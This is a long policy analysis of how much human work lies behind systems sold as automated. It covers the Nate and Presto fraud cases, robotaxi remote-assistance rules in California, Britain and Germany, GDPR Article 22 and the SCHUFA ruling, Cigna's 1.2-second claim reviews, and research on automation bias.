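The SEC found that Presto had violated section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which prohibits obtaining money through misleading statements when selling securities. A company can violate it through negligence alone. The SEC also found violations of the Securities Exchange Act's rules on company reports and internal controls. It ordered Presto to stop the violations and, after considering the company's poor finances, imposed no fine. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

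### Nate's shopping app

Nate was a New York start-up that promised users they could complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap in its app. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app could "transact online without human intervention", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

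According to the SEC's civil complaint (2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 for Nate's failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most. His figures assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world" and left out problems such as declined credit cards, so they applied to a hypothetical set of users rather than to the orders customers had actually placed. The complaint alleges that people were completing virtually all real orders at the time.

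According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that staff could complete those investors' orders promptly. A test purchase would therefore not have exposed the manual work. In June 2021 an employee confirmed to him in writing that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate later added simple bots that handled a significant share of purchases, so that rate doesn't apply to its whole history.

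Prosecutors say Saniger also restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told employees that the data were a trade secret. Waymo and Tesla gave Senator Markey the same reason for withholding their rates. This isn't evidence of fraud at either company, because a genuine rate can also be commercially valuable. But outsiders can't tell whether a trade-secret claim is legitimate unless someone independent can inspect the figures.

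In April 2025, prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC sued him the same month under the anti-fraud provisions of the two securities laws, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million. He pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). No verdict or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the share of work done by people remains an allegation, based partly on Nate's internal messages.

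Both cases rely on laws that protect investors, so they don't settle what Presto owed to the people ordering food or what Nate owed to its shoppers. Nate's shoppers may have cared more about a stranger handling their address and payment details than about the company's growth prospects.

### Amazon's disputed figure

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and other sensors track what they take, and Amazon charges them afterwards. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales had needed human review in 2022, compared with an internal target of 50. It also reported that the system relied on more than 1,000 workers in India.

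Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said its workers mainly labelled shopping data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits, where the software could not confidently determine what shoppers had bought. It denied that people watched live video of shoppers to produce receipts.

The disagreement may partly concern what counts as review. A worker who corrects a list of purchases before Amazon charges the customer is clearly intervening in the sale, but one who labels the video a month later to train the software is not, because the label doesn't change what the shopper pays. A figure of 700 in 1,000 could be roughly right for both kinds of work together and badly wrong for corrections alone. Amazon didn't publish a figure that would settle the matter, and The Information relied on an unnamed source.

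No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the figure for Just Walk Out, so it isn't an established case of hidden human work, as Presto is, although people often mention the two together. Amazon has confirmed that people had to check some purchases.

### Why a low rate can be dangerous

A company can lower its rate of human intervention by improving its machines or by making them request help less often in uncertain situations. Punishing companies for high rates could encourage either response.

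In the imaginary fleet, 320 of the 400 daily requests were needless confirmations and five prevented dangerous mistakes. Suppose one company with such a fleet improves its software so that 200 of the needless confirmations disappear. Another sets its vehicles to proceed with less certainty, which removes half the requests of every kind. Both can report one request every 100 miles instead of every 50. But the second company's vehicles make two or three dangerous mistakes a day, or about 900 a year, that an assistant would have prevented.

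After the blackout, Waymo decided to have its cars request fewer checks at dark traffic signals. This is an improvement if the cars cross these junctions as safely as before, but it isn't possible to tell from the lower number of requests whether they do. Someone would have to examine how the cars behave at the junctions they now cross without requesting a check.

There is little direct evidence that companies suppress requests in order to improve a public rate, partly because they don't publish one. But California's regulator, the DMV, recognised that caution counted as a problem in the old disengagement reports. When explaining the new system, it said it wanted data on "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". A test driver can now take over early without adding to the count, as long as no malfunction caused the takeover.

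The new measures could encourage companies to keep cars moving through confusing scenes, because a car that stops in its lane and waits for a technician counts as immobilised. Companies can also move human help somewhere the measure doesn't cover. Presto's rate looked good because the people entering the orders worked in another country instead of in the restaurant.

Penalties therefore make more sense for crashes, traffic violations and blocked roads than for requests for help. Regulators still need the request rate to measure how much a service depends on its staff, but they should also check a sample of the decisions that vehicles made without help. A company whose vehicles suppress necessary requests would have a low request rate, but the sample would include some of their mistakes.

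## Which duties follow from a vehicle's label

California requires reports on malfunctions and blocked lanes only for vehicles it classes as autonomous. A company whose cars fall outside that class can carry paying passengers on the same streets without filing them. Other governments also tie permits, staff qualifications and reporting duties to categories of vehicle or worker, so a company can gain a lot by fitting into a category with lighter requirements.

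### The Level 2 gap

California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes driver-assistance systems that can't drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", according to the bill text on LegiScan. A Level 2 car with a driver therefore needs no autonomous-vehicle permit, even if the system does all the steering.

Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area depends on this exclusion. In July 2025 the CPUC said Tesla could carry the public in a non-autonomous car with a driver, but not in an autonomous car, even with a driver, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. Tesla has the type of permit that limousine companies get, a CPUC official said in an interview quoted by Electrek (2026). The official also thought Tesla had no DMV permit, but Aaj TV's *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* reports that it has the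 entry-level one, which is for testing with a human safety monitor.

The entry-level permit would not let Tesla charge for rides, because California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, one of the two sets of rules adopted on 28 April 2026, bans companies from taking fares in test vehicles. Tesla can charge passengers in its Bay Area cars now, at Level 2, but if it declared the cars to be Level 3 or above, it would have to stop charging until it had earned a deployment permit.

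Tesla also has less to report. Unlike Waymo and Zoox, it doesn't have to give the CPUC its vehicles' locations, passenger numbers, mileage or stops of more than two minutes, according to Gizmodo. Tesla lobbied to keep this exemption for Level 2 ride services. SB 572, a 2025 California bill reproduced by LegiPlex, proposed requiring manufacturers to report crashes involving their Level 2 cars.

Requiring a testing programme for every Level 2 car would be excessive, because many ordinary new cars have such systems and each has a licensed driver who watches the road and gets the ticket for running a red light. But this reason for the exclusion is weaker when a company employs the drivers, runs the fleet and advertises the service as a robotaxi. The public then has an interest in how often those drivers have to take over, and no state report contains that figure.

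### What Levels 3 to 5 bring

The California DMV defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. The definition therefore covers a prototype that still needs constant supervision if its maker intends it to work without supervision. Under the rules, having a person on board to monitor a test vehicle doesn't change its status.

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they weren't autonomous because an employee had to monitor them. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars about a week later, and Uber later got a permit.

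Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can look beyond the manufacturer's label when deciding whether a vehicle is autonomous. It may use demonstrations by the company, other regulators' reports and media coverage. The rules seem to let the DMV question Tesla's classification, since Tesla already runs cars in Texas with nobody on board and has promised its customers unsupervised driving. Tesla could reply that the system it uses in California is a different product with a different purpose. So far the state has treated the Bay Area cars as Level 2.

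A company that accepts the autonomous label must get permits in stages. For a robotaxi, the stages are testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a distance of 50,000 miles for each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. A Level 3 car can skip testing without a driver because it will always have one. Applicants also need $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover, and a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver in June 2026, and six had permits to test without one.

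The standards for remote staff applied as soon as the rules took effect in April 2026. On 1 July, police could start issuing notices for traffic violations, and the 30-second rule for emergency officials' calls began. Monthly reports for test vehicles followed in August. July to September was the first full quarter that companies with deployed vehicles had to report.

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires quarterly reports on mileage and, depending on the vehicle's automation level, either immobilisations or system failures. Makers of privately owned cars may leave out the time and place of each event, which protects the owners' privacy but makes patterns harder to find.

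The autonomous label brings stricter rules in some respects, but it can bring lighter penalties for traffic violations. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can give the company a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly found that no penalties are specified for these notices. A driver who committed the same violation in a Level 2 car could be fined and, after enough violations, lose their licence.

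### California's rules for remote staff

The 2026 rules separate remote assistants from remote drivers, and the same standards apply in testing and in commercial service.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Can give "information or advice to an autonomous vehicle to facilitate trip continuation", or new goals | Performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" or the fallback in real time |
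| Individual DMV permit | No | Yes |
| Driving licence | Valid licence | Valid licence for at least three years |
| Driving record | No stated standard | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |
| Fatigue | No specific rule | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk |
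| Power to stop the vehicle | Yes | Yes |

The California DMV originally proposed individual permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants. It dropped them for assistants because assistants don't perform the driving task and may join and leave companies frequently. Not performing the driving task is a good reason to require less of assistants than of drivers. Frequent turnover would make the permits inconvenient to administer, but assistants' driving records could still be relevant.

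The DMV told the California State Assembly that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so remote drivers and remote assistants could both work from abroad when the rules took effect. SB 1246 will require remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States from July 2028. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of robotaxis. An ordinary taxi driver must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day.

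The two definitions also overlap, because California's rule repeats the weakness that Koopman identified in the SAE standard. Under a literal reading, an assistant who answers a car's query about a school bus could count as a remote driver. The DMV probably didn't intend this, because its examples of remote driving are braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

Assistants in California can also do more than give "advice". They must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. They must also be able to immobilise it, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. It would therefore be false for a company to say that its assistants have no power over the vehicle, even though they don't steer it.

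The California DMV will learn more about remote staff than Senator Markey did. For driverless vehicles, the safety case must describe when the vehicles request help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. Aurora and Tesla gave Markey no delay figures. Companies must also explain how they set the number of assistants available, though they don't necessarily have to give the number. The DMV dropped a proposal to make them state how many people retrieve stranded vehicles, after companies said the number changes with operational needs. Companies can redact trade secrets from the public version of the safety case.

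### Britain: who is watching, and who is responsible

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses its own self-driving test rather than SAE levels. A vehicle passes if its maker intended a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

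The British definition doesn't require the person monitoring the vehicle to be inside it. An office employee who watches a video feed, ready to take the controls, could therefore prevent a journey from counting as autonomous, even without ever taking over. In California, by contrast, a vehicle can keep its autonomous status while a test driver watches every move. Assistants who wait for requests, as Waymo's do, would be much less likely to affect the British classification.

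The Act also specifies who is responsible once the government has authorised a vehicle. An "authorised self-driving entity", probably the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how it drives. Two further roles cover the people and companies that use it:

- A **user-in-charge** sits where they could take control but isn't driving. While the system drives, this person is generally immune from prosecution for the way it does so. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the system gives a valid request.
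- A **licensed operator** oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge, and has to detect and respond to problems such as a breakdown.

Self-driving entities and licensed operators can commit a criminal offence if they give false safety information or withhold information they must provide. This could make evasive answers about remote staff riskier than they were in Markey's investigation, although the regulator would first have to request the information.

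The Act lets the government reserve certain words for authorised vehicles and makes it an offence to use them to market any other vehicle. A second offence covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. In 2025 the government consulted on a list of protected terms that included "self-driving" and "driverless". California has a comparable rule, but the DMV limits it to advertising for the sale or lease of a vehicle. The rule may not cover the name "Robotaxi" on a service that sells rides. The DMV's case against Tesla concerned the names of features in cars for sale.

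Much of the British system still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme for passenger services, and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. For now, the Act shows more about how a legislature can divide responsibility than about whether the division works.

### Germany's technical supervisor

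Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle it covers to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres for it. If a parked lorry blocks the lane and the car can't legally go round it, the car stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line. The supervisor checks the data and approves the manoeuvre only if it would not endanger anyone. The car then carries it out by itself.

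The supervisor must also respond to warnings about the vehicle's condition and contact the passengers when it enters a minimal risk condition, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. In Koopman's terms, this person is a decider with some of a supervisor's powers, despite the title. The detailed 2022 regulation required technical supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification as well as a driving licence, which is far more than California requires of a remote assistant.

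German law has the most demanding record-keeping rules. The vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of approved manoeuvres and the commands sent to the vehicle from outside. Intervention by the technical supervisor is one of the events that trigger storage. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, the national vehicle regulator, can demand these data and, with mileage for the same period, could work out an intervention rate. But the law doesn't require companies to publish the rate, so passengers may know no more than they do in California.

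Approving a manoeuvre doesn't make the technical supervisor a driver. A separate German regulation covers remote driving and took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. Under it, the person at the remote controls counts as the driver, and remote driving is permitted only in approved areas.

### US crash reports and the bills in Congress

NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers Level 2 systems as well as higher levels, but its requirements are lighter for Level 2. Since June 2025, companies have had to report a Level 2 crash only if it is relatively serious, for example because it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. For Levels 3 to 5, they must also report many crashes that caused only property damage. The California State Assembly counted 927 reported crashes involving autonomous vehicles in the 12 months before its June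 2026 hearing.

These reports can identify a remote driver, as they did for Tesla, but only after a crash. The order's 30-second rule may also exclude a crash that happens 40 seconds after a remote driver takes over. California now requires companies to send the state full copies of their federal reports on crashes there, and to keep using the same format if NHTSA withdraws the order. This protects the existing data but doesn't change the 30-second rule.

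Two pending bills would change what the federal government collects. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for their automated systems and would restrict states' power to regulate how those systems perform. A safety case could cover what remote staff do and what happens if they don't answer, but the public would learn little from it unless the final law required those details and gave the public access to them. The restriction on state law also needs careful wording, or companies might use it to challenge California's rules on remote staff.

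The AV Safety Data Act focuses on reporting and would add information such as mileage and unplanned stops to the crash data. Regulators and researchers could then calculate how often vehicles get stuck, which would be useful indirect evidence of how much they depend on people. The data would still omit the many occasions when an assistant answers a question before the vehicle has stopped for long, so neither bill would replace the reporting of interventions.

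### One taxi, two kinds of remote staff

Suppose a driverless taxi can always reach a safe stop by itself, and its remote staff can only advise it. The company then gives those staff a steering wheel and pedals so that they can drive the taxi at low speed when it gets stuck. If nothing else changes, the taxi remains at Level 4 because it doesn't need them for the fallback.

| Rules | Staff can only advise | Staff can also drive |
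|---|---|---|
| California | Autonomous-vehicle permits, plus trained assistants with valid driving licences | The same vehicle permits, plus a DMV permit and driving-record check for each remote driver, and a plan for managing fatigue |
| Britain, once the full Act is in force | An authorised vehicle and a licensed operator | The same while the system drives unwatched, but not while a person steers or watches ready to intervene at once |
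| Germany | A technical supervisor and stored records of interventions | The same for autonomous driving, with separate rules and a legal driver whenever a person steers |
| US crash order | Reports of crashes within 30 seconds of automated driving | The same, although a crash later in a remote drive may fall outside the order |

Companies benefit most clearly from the milder label in California. A company with 300 remote staff needs no individual permits if it calls them all assistants, but needs 300 if they can all drive. It could reduce that number by giving the controls only to a team of 20, which would improve safety if those 20 were better trained. But it could also try to redesign the controls so that staff move the vehicle without "driving" it.

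The line between remote driving and other remote help can be fine, as with Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car to leave a fast road. Waymo doesn't regard using the tool as remote driving, but the regulation's definition covers performing even part of the driving task in real time, so the DMV could reasonably disagree. Waymo still gives the job to specially trained staff, which matters more for safety than what the job is called, but another company might not.

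The company could go further by putting an employee in the driver's seat and describing the system as Level 2. If California accepted that description, the company would no longer need autonomous-vehicle permits or have to report immobilisations, and it could charge for rides immediately. Because it would have to pay a driver in every car, the Level 2 label makes little sense for a permanent business, but it makes more sense for a company that wants revenue and road experience while it works towards removing the drivers.

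In Britain the incentive is partly reversed, because a company that wants its vehicle to count as self-driving has a reason not to let anyone watch it too closely. Regulators should be careful about this, since a human monitor could still be useful in the first weeks of a new service. The Act would be easier to defend if companies could add temporary monitoring under a permit without making it unclear who is legally responsible.

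### Design intent or actual human involvement?

Classifying vehicles by design intent lets regulators act before a company removes the driver. A robotaxi also stays at the same level when an assistant helps it past roadworks, and a test vehicle remains subject to oversight even when its test driver is paying attention. Uber's argument in 2016 would have exempted prototypes when their software was least reliable.

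The weakness of basing a permit on a vehicle's intended level of automation is that the company knows its own intentions better than anyone else, and can describe them differently to investors and regulators. The regulator also can't tell from such a permit how often somebody has to help the vehicle.

Classifying by actual involvement would deal with that problem. A company could not avoid duties by calling a remote driver an assistant. Companies whose staff made hundreds of difficult decisions a day would face closer scrutiny than those whose staff mostly confirmed the vehicle's own assessments. But involvement changes from minute to minute and is expensive to check. If more help led to heavier duties, companies would also have a reason to stop their vehicles from requesting it. And if having a human watcher always moved a vehicle into a class with lighter duties, a company could escape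 the testing rules by hiring someone to watch.

It is better to use each test for a different decision. Design intent, checked against demonstrations and the company's public promises, should determine whether a vehicle needs a permit. The work people actually do should determine their training, licences and working hours, and what the company must report about them. California has adopted much of this division, but it still relies on companies to describe the human role and doesn't require them to count how often people perform it.

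## When "reviewed by a human" changes the law on automated decisions

European law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and California law lets only a qualified professional refuse some medical claims. Companies in lending, hiring and insurance therefore often benefit when their staff seem to do a lot, whereas robotaxi companies benefit when their staff seem to do little. The label "reviewed by a human" can be valuable to a company even if the reviewer barely looks at the case.

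### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. People don't have to invoke the right, because the EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

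Three exceptions allow a company to fully automate a decision: a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person makes the decision with a machine's help, although the rest of the GDPR still does. Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm", even though a literal reading of the article would allow it. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision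 as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Neither text specifies how long a review must take, or how many decisions reviewers must change, for the review to be meaningful.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

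If SCHUFA was right that it had not made the decision, it would not have owed OQ an explanation of the score, and the lender could not have given a proper one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court that referred the case saw this as a gap in legal protection.

The CJEU closed the gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of actual practice, in which a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

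After this ruling, Article 22 can apply even if a bank employee is at the end of the process. The ruling also makes the override rate, the share of a machine's decisions that reviewers change, useful as legal evidence. But the Court set no threshold. Article 22 would presumably cover a score that led to refusal 99% of the time, but might not cover one that did so 60% of the time. The case also concerned a company that sells scores, so it doesn't directly settle how closely a lender must check refusals by its own software.

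### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about nominal review concerns PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a process used by the US health insurer Cigna. For each treatment on a bill, software checks whether the patient's diagnosis code is on a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.

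In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and one doctor refused 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said they would "click and submit", and that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take only 100 hours of doctors' time. The busiest doctor's 121,000 would take about 40 hours, or one working week out of the two months. The 1.2 seconds is an average, so if doctors signed in batches, they may not have looked at most of the claims individually.

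Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in the process, and that no patient goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. It also said that PxDx only matches codes and "does not involve algorithms". Cigna (2025), its formal answer to a lawsuit, again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Matching codes against a list is a simple algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. But the main charge is about what doctors did with the claims that the software did not pay, and neither the 94% figure nor the denial that PxDx is an algorithm addresses that.

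Cigna makes its better defence in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor may need very little time to see that the code on the bill isn't for one of them.

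The code may not describe the patient well, which weakens this defence. ProPublica reported on a Maryland man, himself a doctor, whose $350 vitamin D test confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

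One such case can't show how many refusals were wrong, and neither can appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If half of those patients won, Cigna could truthfully say it had reversed just 2.5% of its refusals, although nobody had looked again at the other 95%.

#### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors approved the refusals. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

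The patients also relied on a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that, by the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

This is an important ruling on what "a doctor decides" means, but it doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did, because at that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true. The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. The remaining legal claims are about how Cigna made its decisions, so an insurer could be right to refuse a bill and still break its promise that a doctor would decide.

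By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask to sue as a class. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027, so there may be no finding on the disputed review time until then.

### Ten thousand decisions and five reviewers

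Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 decisions a day, and five employees review them all in an eight-hour day. If nobody takes a break, they have 14.4 seconds for each decision, which is 12 times Cigna's reported average. That might be enough time to check that a photo shows a valid passport, but not to read a loan file. If a proper reading takes three minutes, five people can read 800 files a day, and the lender would need 63 people to read all 10,000.

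Time per case can therefore show that a claimed review could not have happened. It is weaker evidence that a review did happen, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. An average can also hide very uneven attention. If the five reviewers spent three minutes on each of 700 files, they would have about two seconds for each of the other 9,300, and the average would still be 14.4 seconds.

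The override rate seems to fill this gap, but it is easy to misread. Here are three possible days at the lender:

| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, idle reviewers | Decent software, erratic reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Decisions that reviewers change | 20 | 20 | 500 |
| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 18 | 20 | 10 |
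| Correct decisions that reviewers spoil | 2 | 0 | 490 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 980 | 680 |

The first two days have the same override rate, but one leaves 4 wrong decisions and the other 980. On the third day the reviewers look the most independent, but they more than triple the number of errors. A regulator that demanded a minimum override rate could push careful reviewers to act like those on the third day.

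To tell these days apart, the lender has to know how many errors the reviewers miss. It could plant 100 wrong decisions among the real ones and cancel them before they took effect. Careful reviewers would catch about 90 and idle ones about two. Or an independent reviewer could decide 300 random cases again without seeing the original decisions. About 29 of the original decisions would be wrong on the second day, and probably none on the first. Both methods need a standard for what counts as wrong. Setting one is difficult in lending because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the audit would have to look for breaches of the lender's own rules.

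The lender could also use its five reviewers better by sending them only the 800 hardest cases, with three minutes for each. But the other 9,200 decisions would then be solely automated, and Article 22 would apply to those with significant effects. Spreading the reviewers over every case makes the reviews worse, but it lets the lender label every decision "reviewed by a human" and claim that Article 22 doesn't apply. The European guidelines against token involvement should remove this advantage, but authorities can enforce them only if they can see the time records and override rates.

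### Do reviewers notice the machine's mistakes?

Several experiments have tested whether people catch errors when they do have time to look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

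Training people about AI doesn't seem to stop them from accepting its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73%, while the rest averaged 85%. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but the doctors had more preparation than most reviewers are likely to get.

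Hiring decisions show a similar pattern. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the system favoured candidates of one race, participants also favoured those candidates in up to 90% of cases.

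Evidence from real work is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who used a risk score to help screen calls about possible child abuse. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had the caller's account and other records, which probably helped them recognise a score that made no sense. A reviewer who sees only the machine's answer and a few codes is much less likely to notice such an error.

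### Ben Green's critique and Article 14

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that lawmakers rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame frontline staff when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

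The experiments on deference support the first part of his argument. The child-abuse study suggests that it has limits, because staff there prevented some of the harm that the faulty scores could have caused. Testing a proposed form of review, as Green suggests, would help show whether reviewers can prevent such harm or can only agree with the system.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly anticipates his criticism. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

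- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

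These duties are more concrete than the word "solely" in the GDPR, and a reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case could hardly meet them. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. It addresses deference mainly by making reviewers aware of the risk, and the trained doctors in Pakistan were presumably aware of it.

The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates that law's publication to 24 July. Systems in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

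Even then, Article 14 will cover only what the Act defines as AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that simply follows rules written by people, so a European insurer's code-matching process might not be covered if it worked like Cigna's. But Article 22 would still be relevant, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

### Medicine's three labels

The American Medical Association (AMA) has tried to make labels for medical software more precise. It publishes the CPT codes that US doctors use to report and bill for their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, sorts software into three categories by what it produces, and divides the "autonomous" category into three levels:

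| Label | What the software produces | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a score or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, without an independent conclusion | Uses the measure in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it |
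| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect unless someone stops it | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it |
| Autonomous, Level III | A change in care that starts automatically | Oversees the results and can intervene |

The three autonomous levels roughly match the approval, veto and act-then-inform steps on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. They are more informative than "reviewed by a human" because they show whether care waits for the physician's decision. "Autonomous" is still a surprising name for Level I, where nothing happens until a physician agrees.

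The labels can also affect payment. The AMA says in *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* that they help insurers match coverage and payment to the software's actual role. The number of codes classified this way has grown from one in 2021 to 43, but most of the new ones are temporary codes for collecting evidence. A code also doesn't guarantee that an insurer will pay.

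Existing billing codes usually cover a physician's work with augmentative software, so a physician may earn nothing extra for thinking carefully about a risk score. When Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, set a price for autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease, it included no physician work. This makes sense if no physician needs to read the image, but a physician who checks the software's result is not paid for it.

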